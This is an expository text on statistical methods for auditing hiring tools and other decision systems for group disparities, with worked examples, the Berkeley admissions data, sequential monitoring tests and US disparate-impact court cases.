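Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in six measures of the differences among groups, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups, and every measure overstated the true differences. To correct this, they calculate the variance of the groups' rates and subtract the variance expected from sampling error. In the example of 14 groups, these two variances both average 0.0021, so the corrected estimate averages zero, which is the true variance.

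To put an interval around an estimate like this, analysts often use the bootstrap, which redraws the records at random, with replacement, many times. The redrawing adds its own noise, so Lum and colleagues subtract that too. When they tested an income-prediction model on census data, its success in identifying high earners appeared to vary by race and by age under the uncorrected intervals, but the corrected intervals included zero. The corrected variance is a much fairer summary than the worst ratio, though it doesn't identify which group is doing badly.

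### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

To find that group, an auditor can test each group against all the other applicants. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 51% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51. Statisticians call this probability the family-wise error rate. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of tests, so each group's p-value has to fall below 0.05/14, or 0.0036. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent.

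Correcting for multiple tests makes an audit more likely to miss real harm. Suppose the screener's true rate is 20% for one group of 100 and 30% for the other 1,300 applicants. An uncorrected test would detect the gap a little over half the time, while a corrected one would detect it about one time in five. To detect it 80% of the time, an auditor would need about 1.8 times as many applicants with the correction as without it.

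For 2,592 groups, the figure rises only to about 3.3 times. Subdividing reduces statistical power far more than the correction does, because going from 14 groups to 2,592 makes the average group 185 times smaller.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Bonferroni. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the flagged groups. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with k × 0.05/14, and finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that limit. The auditor then flags the groups with the k smallest p-values. Suppose the four smallest are 0.002, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.013, and the rest exceed 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.0036, 0.0071, 0.0107 and 0.0143, so the procedure flags four groups, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

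This leniency depends on several groups showing a disparity. If only one group has a small p-value, its limit is 0.0036, the same as Bonferroni's. Benjamini–Hochberg would therefore be little better than Bonferroni at detecting a moderate gap in a single intersectional group.

The calculation changes when the auditor wants to certify that no group suffers a harmful gap. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an "optimist," who presumes that the system treats every group well enough, with a "pessimist," who presumes that it fails at least one. They test each group against a minimum standard. If the standard were 70% accuracy, the system would pass the optimist's test for a group of ten people with only five correct results, but would need nine to pass the pessimist's.

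The pessimist's approach extends the non-inferiority test to many groups, and certifying a tool for all of them requires no Bonferroni correction. The tool must pass every group's test, so if one group has an unacceptable gap, the tool can be certified only if it wrongly passes that group's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But good tools will often fail. With 14 independent tests and an 80% chance of passing each, a tool would pass all of them only about 4% of the time.

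### Searching for subgroups

With 14 groups, an auditor can list them all. Kearns and colleagues wanted a method for cases with too many to list. They call a system fair if, for every subgroup in a chosen class,

(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's selection rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the auditor sets.

Searching for a subgroup that breaks this limit is a prediction problem. Suppose a screener selects half of all applicants, and someone tries to predict its decisions from protected attributes alone. If the decisions are unrelated to those attributes, no rule will do better than a coin toss. If the screener selects fewer than half of Black women over 40, a rule that predicts rejection for them and selection for everyone else will do slightly better. Conversely, a rule that does better than a coin toss can be used to find a group with a gap.

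Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing subgroups is equivalent to a weak form of agnostic learning, the problem of finding a useful rule when there may be no perfect one. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can solve every case of this problem, even when the subgroups are simple combinations such as "Black and female and over 40."

Ordinary learning methods often succeed anyway. Kearns and colleagues, for example, used regression to search a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes. If such a search finds a subgroup, anyone can check its selection rate. Finding none proves much less, because the system may be fair or the search may have missed the subgroup.

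The weighting by population share is a more serious weakness for hiring audits. In the opening table, Black women are 40 of 1,040 applicants, and their selection rate is 30 points below the overall rate. White men are 600 of the 1,040, and their rate is two points below. Both groups score 0.0115 because the score depends only on the number of selections a group loses relative to the overall rate, which is 12 for each. The total exclusion of Black women therefore gets the same score as a slight disadvantage for white men.

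Kearns and colleagues include the weight because nobody can estimate rates reliably for tiny groups. Himmelreich and colleagues reply that the weight lowers the standard for the people fairness rules are supposed to protect. If a group's share is below γ, no disparity is large enough to fail the test. The weight could also discourage data collection. A 70-point gap scores 0.007 when a group supplies 1% of the records and 0.14 when it supplies 20%, so an employer could turn a pass into a fail by gathering more records from that group, even if the screener stayed the same.

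### Bounds that hold for every group at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer stronger guarantees using only the system's outputs on records that its developers did not use for training. They treat certifying a group as acceptable and flagging it as harmed as separate tasks. They consider a false certificate more damaging than a false flag, so they control the family-wise error rate for certificates and the false discovery rate for flags.

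For certificates, the method bootstraps the records. In each redrawn sample, it scales every group's estimation error for group size and takes the largest. The 95th percentile of these largest errors determines how far to widen the bounds for every group. The method is less conservative than Bonferroni because it accounts for the overlap between groups, such as women and Black women.

As the sample grows, the probability that any of the bounds is wrong approaches 5%. The proof assumes that the records are independent draws from the population of interest. In smaller samples, the probability of an error can exceed the chosen limit. In one simulation with a 10% limit, at least one false certificate appeared in 17% of trials with 400 records and in 9.5% of trials with 1,600.

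With small samples, the method also fails to certify most of the groups that it should. In another simulation, it certified 15% of these groups when it had 100 records and 71% when it had 1,600. Rescaling makes the bounds usable for many more groups than the basic version does, but they remain wide for very small groups.

Cherian and Candès applied the flagging method to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They looked for combinations of race, sex and age in which the tool wrongly labeled people high-risk at a rate at least five percentage points above average. They flagged nearly every group under 25, and among Black defendants they traced the disparity mainly to younger people, a pattern that a comparison by race alone would have missed.

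### Borrowing strength from other groups

Hierarchical models try to get more out of small groups by assuming that groups resemble one another. They move each group's observed rate toward a common value, and they move small groups furthest. In a simple version, the estimate is

(w × overall rate + n × group's rate) / (w + n)

where n is the group's size and w depends on how much the true rates vary. If the overall rate is 30% and the true rates have a standard deviation of five points, w is about 83.

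This shrinkage usually improves accuracy across the groups as a whole, because extreme rates in small groups are often due to chance. It can also hide a real outlier. For the 40 Black women in the opening table, the formula estimates a selection rate of 20%, although the screener selected none of them. If only eight had applied and the screener had rejected them all, the estimate would be 27%, or 0.91 of the overall rate.

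Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible regression, which combines information from groups that share an attribute, such as all patients over 80. It also includes a term for every combination of attributes. Without those terms, a model with one effect for sex and another for race would find both effects to be zero in the opening table and estimate 30% for everyone, including Black women. The regression penalizes large terms, so a combination with an unusual rate needs enough data to overcome the penalty.

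On two public datasets and several partly simulated ones, Herlihy and colleagues' estimates were considerably more accurate than separate calculations for each group, especially for small groups. This is good evidence that the method lowers error overall, but its estimate for any particular group may still be inaccurate. The method works best when a group is treated like related groups, and discrimination against one combination of attributes breaks that pattern. Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether a simpler model fits the data, which could reveal the break if the group is large enough. An auditor who uses shrinkage should also publish the raw counts.

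### Tests that adapt to group size

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) developed the method of switching between Wald tests and Bayesian inference that appears in Ferrara's 2026 thesis. The method compares each group with everyone outside it. The auditor uses the Wald test if there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group, and the Bayesian test otherwise. The Wald test keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level in large samples. The Bayesian test uses a flat prior by default.

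The method is more stable than a fixed threshold. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data 20 times, training and auditing a model each time. For one small group, a ten-point threshold flagged unfairness in about half of the audits, while their test gave the same result in all of them.

They calculate that if a system rejects 90% of all applicants, the test can't detect a disadvantage in a group with fewer than 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer, because a system that treated the group like everyone else would reject all 35 members about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025), which is the usual limit for one direction of a 5% test.

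The procedure tests one group at a time, so an auditor who runs it on 14 groups still has to correct for multiple tests. With a Bonferroni correction, the minimum group size rises from 35 people to about 60. A smaller group could have every applicant rejected without producing a significant result, so the auditor should report that group as inconclusive.

### Leaving out the smallest groups

Auditors often drop such groups instead. The 2% exception in the Uniform Guidelines permits this, and New York City's audit rule lets auditors exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. Lum and colleagues warn that removing small groups may further marginalize already marginalized people. If the opening table had left out Black women, the lowest remaining ratio would have been 0.78, for white men.

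A group's percentage of applicants is also a poor guide to whether there is enough data. The percentage rule would drop a group that makes up 1.5% of 100,000 applicants, although its 1,500 members are plenty for many of these tests. It would keep a group that makes up 10% of 100 applicants, which has only ten members.

Merging small groups into an "other" category, which Herlihy and colleagues describe as common practice, brings back the masking problem. If a screener rejects most Native American applicants and selects most Pacific Islanders, the merged group's selection rate can look average. An auditor could report the two groups separately. If a group is so small that publishing its results might identify someone, the auditor could give the counts confidentially to a regulator, who could pool them over several years.

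## Statistical theory: comparing results when the applicant pool changes

An auditor who combines several years of records, or compares this year's audit with last year's, has to consider who applied as well as how the system treated them. Suppose a résumé screener passes 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, regardless of group. In the first year, half the applicants in each of two groups are experienced. The employer then runs a recruiting drive in group B, which brings in 1,500 more inexperienced applicants.

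| | Experienced | Inexperienced | All | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both years | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400 of 1,000 | 40% | |
| Group B, first year | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400 of 1,000 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Group B, second year | 300 of 500 | 400 of 2,000 | 700 of 2,500 | 28% | 0.70 |

Only 20% of group B's applicants in the second year are experienced, so the group's selection rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. The impact ratio falls to 0.70, although the screener has not changed and the number of people it passes from group B has risen from 400 to 700. An employer that cared only about the ratio would cancel the drive. A significance test does not help, because the gap is not due to chance (z = 6.9).

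The impact ratio therefore depends on both the system and the applicant pool. The Uniform Guidelines allow for this with an exception for recruiting programs that make the minority or female candidates "atypical of the normal pool" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

### People who never apply

A change in the pool can also hide a disparity. Suppose another screener passes 60% of experienced and 20% of inexperienced applicants from group A, but only 50% and 10% from group B. Group A's applicants are again half experienced, so its selection rate is 40%. In group B, 1,200 people want the job, and half of them are experienced. If they all apply, the screener passes 360 of them, or 30%, and the impact ratio is 0.75. If 400 of the inexperienced ones hear about the employer's reputation and stay away, the screener passes 320 of the remaining 800, or 40%, and the ratio is 1.00.

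If the reputation deterred half of group B regardless of experience, the ratio would stay at 0.75, but half as many people from group B would pass. The Guidelines' exception for discouraged applicants lets agencies count a smaller gap as adverse impact. But the employer's records do not include people who never applied, so an auditor needs outside data on who might have applied. Courts have had to decide which outside population is the right comparison.

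### The Berkeley admissions study

Combining unlike applicants can reverse the direction of a gap, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. A well-known example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for fall 1973. According to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, so the women's admission rate was about 0.80 times the men's. In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analyzed the records to find the departments responsible. Few had a statistically significant gap, and about as many departments seemed to favor women as men.

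Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men applied | Men admitted | Women applied | Women admitted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% | 1.32 |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% | 1.08 |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% | 0.92 |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% | 1.06 |
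| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% | 0.86 |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% | 1.17 |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% | 0.67 |

Women's admission rate is at least four-fifths of men's in every department, but only two-thirds of men's overall. Only department A fails the four-fifths rule, and there men have the lower rate, at 0.76 of the women's. More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted over 60% of their applicants, but only 7% of the women did. The other women applied to departments that were harder for both sexes to enter.

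Freedman and colleagues remove the effect of these choices by applying each sex's departmental admission rates to the same mix of applicants, using the combined number of men and women in each department. The overall rates become 39% for men and 43% for women.

### Combining strata with the Mantel–Haenszel test

The Mantel–Haenszel test turns this kind of comparison into a significance test. It compares men and women only within strata, which here are the departments, and then adds up the results. Department A admitted 601 of its 933 applicants. At that rate it would have admitted about 70 of its 108 women, but it admitted 89. The test sums these differences and divides by the typical size of a chance difference:

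z = Σ(women admitted − women expected) / √ΣV

V = (women × men × admitted × rejected) / [N²(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of applicants to a department, and each department has its own V. Based on counts worked back from the percentages, the six departments admitted 557 women, compared with an expected 542. The denominator is 12.4, so z is 1.2 and the p-value is 0.22. A z-test on the totals, ignoring departments, gives a z of 9.6 in the men's favor. Bickel and colleagues pooled the campus data while accounting for departments and found a small but statistically significant bias in favor of women.

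In the opening example, the Mantel–Haenszel z would be zero because the screener treats the two groups identically at each level of experience. The test is also useful when every stratum is small. An auditor could combine data from 100 job openings that each had ten applicants, even though no single opening has enough data by itself.

### Checking whether the strata agree

Combining results across strata can hide opposite gaps. If a screener passes 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for one job, and the reverse for another, the combined z-statistic is exactly zero. The Breslow–Day test checks whether the strata are similar enough to combine.

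The Breslow–Day test checks whether one odds ratio fits every department. A group's odds of admission are the number admitted divided by the number rejected, and the odds ratio is the women's odds divided by the men's. For the six Berkeley departments, the combined Mantel–Haenszel estimate is 1.10. The test calculates how many women each department would have admitted if its odds ratio had been 1.10. For each department, it squares the difference between this number and the actual number and divides by the variance, then adds up the results. If one odds ratio fits all six departments, the total should be around five, one less than the number of departments. The actual total is 18.8, with a p-value of 0.002.

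Department A accounts for 14 of the 18.8. Women's odds of admission there were 2.9 times men's. The other five departments together admitted about four fewer women than expected, a difference well within the range of chance. An auditor should therefore report department A separately, because the combined figure of 1.10 does not describe it.

A nonsignificant Breslow–Day result is weak evidence that the strata have the same odds ratio, because the test has little power when the strata are small. Strata with equal odds ratios can also have very different impact ratios. An odds ratio of 0.5 corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.53 if 10% of male applicants are selected, but 0.91 if 90% are.

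### When to adjust for a qualification

Departments were reasonable strata at Berkeley because applicants chose them and each department made its own decisions. Other adjustments can hide the disparity an auditor is looking for. If an auditor of Duke Power's hiring in *Griggs* had compared Black applicants only with white applicants who had the same schooling, the auditor would have missed the effect of the diploma requirement.

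The adjusted comparison shows whether a system treats people with the same qualification alike, while the unadjusted one shows whether its criteria, including that qualification, exclude more of one group. In the opening example, experience explains the whole gap. Comparing applicants with similar experience is fair if experience predicts performance in the job. Otherwise, adjusting for experience excuses a disparity that the employer cannot justify.

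Adjusting for a qualification also fails when the employer or the tool produced that qualification. In the extreme case, the qualification is the screener's own "job fit" score. If the screener passes everyone above a cutoff, applicants with the same score always get the same decision, so the adjusted gap is zero no matter how biased the score is. Similarly, if managers mark women down, adjusting for the managers' ratings in an audit of promotions would hide their bias.

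When analysts compare applicants on several qualifications, the number of strata grows quickly, so they often turn to regression. Maxwell and Jones (1976), in *Female and Male Admission to Graduate School*, recommended balancing the groups or using analysis of covariance, a form of regression, when looking for discrimination. In every program where they found an advantage for one sex, that sex had fewer applicants. Berkeley's department A fits this pattern, since women made up only 108 of its 933 applicants. Regression can handle many qualifications at once, but the auditor still has to decide which to include.

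### What can change after an audit

The recruiting drive changed the mix of applicants but not the screener or the value of experience. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It can greatly change the impact ratio, as the opening table shows.

The link between a qualification and success can also change, which is known as concept shift. If experience stopped predicting performance, the screener would keep passing the same people and the ratio would not change. But the employer would lose its justification for any disparity caused by screening for experience. Nobody could detect this from selection rates, so the employer would have to validate the tool again with recent data.

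Finally, the vendor may update the model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies which updates leave an audited gap in selection rates unchanged. The vendor gives the auditor a set of models it might switch to, and the auditor uses a sample of the current system's decisions to identify those with the same gap. Ajarra and Basu prove that the auditor can do this for any finite set of models, but not for every infinite set. An earlier method required the updated model to give the same answers on a set of test cases, which left almost no room for real updates. Their method is more flexible, but it requires the vendor to disclose its plans, and its guarantee assumes that the applicant population stays the same.

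### How AI-written applications have changed the pool

Employers are receiving more applications, although estimates of the increase vary. The recruiting software firm Employ recorded an average of 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 in 2024, according to the trade publication HR Dive. Another recruiting software company, iCIMS (2025), found that applications in October 2025 were only 9% higher than a year earlier, with about 33 applicants per opening. LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, puts the increase since before the pandemic at 30% (Burleigh, 2026).

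AI is a plausible cause, but these totals do not show whether the mix of applicants has changed. If every group sent 30% more applications with the same range of qualifications, impact ratios would stay the same. The extra applications could still make significance tests unreliable if they come from the same people applying repeatedly.

There is better evidence that AI has changed what an application reveals. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, using a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job. Before such models were widely used, workers who wrote more tailored proposals were more likely to complete the job successfully. A proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for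 tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted successful completion. This is concept shift, and a screener that still rewarded tailored proposals would be selecting on a trait that no longer predicted success.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million bids on Freelancer.com, which in April 2023 gave some of its members a tool that wrote cover letters automatically. The correlation between tailoring a cover letter to the job and getting a callback then fell by 52%. Employers gave more weight to reputation scores, which summarize workers' past work on the platform, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues suggest that this may favor established workers over newcomers. If newcomers come disproportionately from one group, an impact ratio could fall, although the study did not measure selection rates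 by sex or race.

The effect of AI can also differ between groups of applicants. In the journal version of *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) report experiments in hiring and start-up investing. They estimate that giving applicants access to ChatGPT lowered evaluators' screening accuracy by 4% to 9% overall but raised it for applicants from non-English-speaking countries. A pre-ChatGPT audit of outcomes by national origin could therefore be a poor guide to the same employer's decisions now.

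When the screener is a language model, the applicant's choice of writing tool may matter too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes simulations with three models in which candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted if they used the screener's own model to write their résumé summaries than if they submitted human-written ones. A later paper, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), also reports a preference independent of candidate quality.

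Such a preference would create a large group disparity only if the groups used very different tools. Suppose a screener passes 28% of applicants who use the favored model and 20% of other applicants. If 60% of men and 40% of women use it, the selection rates are 24.8% for men and 23.2% for women, and the impact ratio is 0.94.

It is hard to say how long an audit stays valid, but these changes can happen quickly. Cui and colleagues found that the value of tailoring began to decline within a month of the tool's launch. An employer that audits once a year could easily be relying on results from before such a change.

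### Reweighting an old audit

If the system has not changed, an auditor can estimate how it would treat a new pool by reweighting the old records. The weight for each type of applicant within a group is

(share of the group in the new pool) / (share of the group in the old pool)

In group B, the share of experienced applicants fell from 50% to 20%, so the old records get a weight of 0.4 for experienced applicants and 1.6 for inexperienced ones. The reweighted selection rate is 28%, which the auditor could have predicted before the recruiting drive began. Freedman and colleagues used the same principle to compare men and women using a common mix of departments. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) uses reweighting to simulate a change in group proportions without collecting new data.

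Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every type of applicant in the new pool must also appear in the old one. If every first-year applicant had experience, the old records contain no information about how the screener treats people without it, and calculating their weight would require dividing by zero.

Estimates are also imprecise when the old and new pools overlap only a little. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 old applicants were inexperienced, but 80% of the new pool is. Each of those 20 records would get a weight of 40, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 31 equally weighted records. In the earlier example, with weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 735.

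The method also assumes that the weights capture every relevant difference between the pools. The inexperienced people who responded to the drive may have had weaker résumés than the inexperienced people who applied before it. AI-written applications are especially difficult because old records may contain few résumés like them. An auditor who can still submit inputs to the tool would do better to run it on a sample of new applications.

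Another approach is to state how much the pool can change before the audit's result no longer holds. In the first example, a group's selection rate is 20% plus 0.4 times its percentage of experienced applicants. If that percentage stays between 40% and 60% in both groups, their selection rates stay between 36% and 44%, and the impact ratio cannot fall below 0.82. If it can range from 35% to 65%, the ratio could be as low as 0.74. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) generalizes this by finding the worst result among all populations within a chosen distance of the observed one. An employer could compare each month's applicants with the stated range and order a new audit when the pool falls outside it. But someone has to choose the range, and a wide one will make many acceptable tools impossible to certify.

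### Checking the records as they accumulate

An employer could instead test the records continuously, but repeating an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor applies a 5% z-test to all the data so far at five equally spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. It rises to about 19% with ten tests and 32% with 50. An auditor who kept testing forever would eventually flag an even-handed system. Using a stricter significance level for each test fixes the problem but makes real gaps slower to detect.

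Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that permits a look after every decision. They imagine a skeptic who starts with $1 and bets that the system treats two groups differently. At each step, the auditor observes one decision from each group and multiplies the skeptic's money by

1 + λ(Y₀ − Y₁)

where Y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. The stake λ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and the skeptic has to choose it before seeing the decisions. With a stake of 0.2, the money grows by 20% if only the applicant from the first group passes, shrinks by 20% if only the other passes, and otherwise stays the same.

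If the groups' selection rates are equal, the bets are fair and the skeptic's expected wealth stays at $1. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The auditor can check constantly and stop as soon as the skeptic's wealth reaches $20.

The stake adapts to earlier results, so the skeptic's money tends to grow if there is a persistent gap between the two rates. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the best stake is 0.2, and a skeptic who knew this from the start would need about 300 pairs of decisions on average. A real auditor needs more because they have to estimate the best stake from the results. As the gap narrows, the number of pairs needed grows roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the square of the gap.

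Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how often chance would produce a gap that large. On credit, census and insurance data, the uncorrected permutation tests produced far too many false alarms, and the corrected ones were usually slower than the betting test. In another experiment, they switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test still kept false alarms within the limit, while even the corrected permutation tests sometimes exceeded it.

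An alarm from the betting test means that the two groups' selection rates differ among the people applying, whatever the reason. In the opening example, the test would eventually raise an alarm after the recruiting drive, even though the screener had not changed. The auditor would then need a stratified comparison to find the cause. The test may also miss a temporary gap.

CUSUM, an older method from industrial quality control, is designed to catch changes that come late. It keeps a running total of how far the gap exceeds a tolerated level, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Because of the resets, a long fair period does not delay detection of a later change. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so auditors choose the threshold by weighing the average time between false alarms against the delay in detecting a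 real change. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies CUSUM to gaps between groups in clinical risk models, describes this use as an initial probe.

Neither method certifies that a gap is acceptably small. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that can conclude either that the gap is acceptably small or that it is too large. The auditor sets a limit on the gap and repeatedly compares how well the data fit a gap above the limit with how well they fit one below it. The audit ends when one fits much better or when the budget runs out, in which case the result is inconclusive.

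One experiment tested an auditor that could stop before using its full budget of 4,000 queries. The models it audited predicted whether people earn over $50,000, and the allowed gap between the sexes was five percentage points. When the true gap was about 17 points, the auditor used about 200 queries on average and rejected the model in all 20 runs. When the gap was about nine points, it used roughly 2,400 queries on average, and between a quarter and a third of the runs were inconclusive. A fixed test using all 4,000 queries was right at least 95% of the time in both cases.

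Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact error rates for the method, and their settings favor the system under audit. The auditor rejects a model when a gap above the limit fits the data 16 times better than one below it, but accepts a model when a gap below the limit fits only about five times better. An auditor could put the burden of proof on the vendor by reversing the two thresholds.

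## Court records: which statistics judges have accepted as proof

In 1977 the Supreme Court began using standard deviations to judge whether chance could explain a gap between groups. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, Rodrigo Partida, a convicted man from Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county discriminated against Mexican Americans when it chose grand jurors. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of the population but only 39% of the people summoned for grand jury service over 11 years (339 of 870).

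If the county had drawn names at random, about 688 of the 870 would have been Mexican American, with a standard deviation of about 12. The actual number was 349 lower, a gap of about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that in large samples a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random.

Lower courts have often treated this remark about two or three standard deviations as a threshold, although it is a loose one. Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about 4.6% of the time and more than three about 0.3% of the time. The choice between two and three did not matter in *Partida*, but it could decide many hiring cases.

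*Castaneda* also concerned intentional discrimination under the Constitution. County officials had picked the names themselves, so ruling out chance cast suspicion on their choices. Ruling out chance proves less about a résumé screener, because the groups being compared might differ in their qualifications.

### Hazelwood and the comparison pool

Three months later, the Court applied the same calculation to hiring in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. The federal government had accused a suburban St. Louis school district of discriminating against Black teachers. Over the two school years from 1972 to 1974, the district hired 405 teachers, 15 of whom were Black.

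The trial judge had compared the district's teachers with its pupils, few of whom were Black. The Supreme Court held that the proper comparison was with qualified teachers in the local labor market, but the parties disagreed about how far that market extended.

| Labor market | Black share of teachers | Black teachers expected among 405 hires | Black teachers hired | Shortfall in standard deviations |
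|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County and the City of St. Louis | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | 6.5 |
| St. Louis County alone | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | 1.7 |

The shortfall of Black teachers was too large to be plausibly explained by chance if the labor market included the city, but it was below two standard deviations if the city was left out. The city's school system had been trying to keep a teaching staff that was half Black, which might have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which labor market to use.

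Even with the smaller market, the result depends on whether the test counts gaps in either direction, which gives a p-value of about 0.08, or only shortfalls of Black teachers, which gives about 0.04. An auditor with complete applicant records can usually avoid the argument over geography by comparing applicants with one another. Outside benchmarks are necessary when the records are missing or when the employer's practices have affected who applies.

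### Dothard and people who did not apply

The Court faced this second problem on the same day, in *Dothard v. Rawlinson*. Dianne Rawlinson had applied to be a prison guard in Alabama, but she weighed less than the required 120 pounds. Guards also had to be at least five feet two inches tall. According to national data, the two requirements together would exclude 41.13% of women but less than 1% of men, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.59.

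Alabama objected that Rawlinson should have used figures for the people who applied. The Court disagreed, because women who knew they were too short or too light might not have applied, and the applicant records would then have understated the effect of the rule. The state also argued that height and weight were related to strength, but it offered no evidence of this, and it could have tested strength directly.

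This approach works well for a published requirement that surveys can measure, such as a minimum height or a college degree. It is much harder to use against an undisclosed screening model. Nobody outside the vendor knows which traits lead to rejection, so a plaintiff cannot look up how common they are in the population.

### Teal and the unfair stage

Five years later, in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Court considered a promotion process that had an unfair stage but a fair overall result. Connecticut required candidates for welfare supervisor to pass a written test before it considered them further.

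| | Black candidates | White candidates | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the written test | 26 of 48 (54%) | 206 of 259 (80%) | 0.68, against Black candidates |
| Received a promotion | 11 of 48 (23%) | 35 of 259 (14%) | 0.59, against white candidates |

The state argued that this "bottom line" answered the complaint, since Black candidates had ended up with the higher promotion rate. The Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. It reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and the 22 Black candidates who failed the test had lost their chance of promotion even if the state later favored others of the same race. In dissent, Justice Powell argued that disparate impact is a claim about groups, so a plaintiff should not be able to ignore the result for the whole group. He also worried that employers would abandon tests or rely on quotas.

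The Uniform Guidelines are more lenient, and agencies generally take no action if the overall process has no adverse impact. An employer could therefore satisfy an agency and still lose in court. Under *Teal*, an employer also cannot excuse a biased screener by showing that its managers corrected the imbalance at the interview stage.

Plaintiffs must isolate the practice that caused the gap. The Supreme Court required this in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about salmon canneries where most unskilled workers were nonwhite and most skilled workers were white. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress kept the requirement but made an exception for processes whose elements cannot be separated for analysis. A plaintiff might use this exception if a vendor's system combined parsing, scoring and ranking so thoroughly that nobody could measure their effects separately. It would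 probably not help a plaintiff who merely lacked access to the vendor's records.

### Do small gaps count?

Courts disagree about whether a statistically significant but small gap is enough proof, even when the plaintiff has measured it in the right pool and at the right stage.

In *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), 50 of 64 Black police officers and 455 of 508 white officers passed a written test for promotion to sergeant. The impact ratio was 0.87, and the gap was 2.68 standard deviations. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, nonetheless held that the test did not have a disparate impact. It reasoned that if two more Black officers had passed, the gap would no longer have been significant. By the z-test, the gap would then have been 1.98 standard deviations, below two but just above the usual 5% cutoff of 1.96.

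The court reached the opposite result in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department tested officers' hair for drugs, and over eight years about 1.3% of tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of tests on white officers and cadets. The city pointed out that nearly everyone passed, and the ratio of the pass rates was 0.99, far above four-fifths. Yet Black officers tested positive more than four times as often.

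The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, refused to require practical significance in addition to statistical significance. It saw no workable definition of practical significance, and it noted that the city could still defend the drug test at the next step. The officers had therefore made out a prima facie case. In a second appeal in 2016, the court accepted that the test was job-related and sent the case back to determine whether the city had refused a less discriminatory alternative.

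In *Disparate Statistics* (2017), the legal scholar Kevin Tobia argues that courts use "practical significance" for two different ideas, the size of a gap and how much confidence the evidence deserves. The Second Circuit's point about two more officers concerned confidence, because it showed that the result was fragile. The gap itself, more than 11 percentage points, was not obviously too small to matter.

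Tobia thinks that courts should always consider confidence, but that the law gives them no basis for dismissing a well-supported disparity as too small. On this view, courts should consider the disparity's size when they assess the employer's defense, where they can ask whether the practice brings enough benefit to justify the harm. Size should not matter when the plaintiff proposes an alternative, since even a small reduction in disparity would count.

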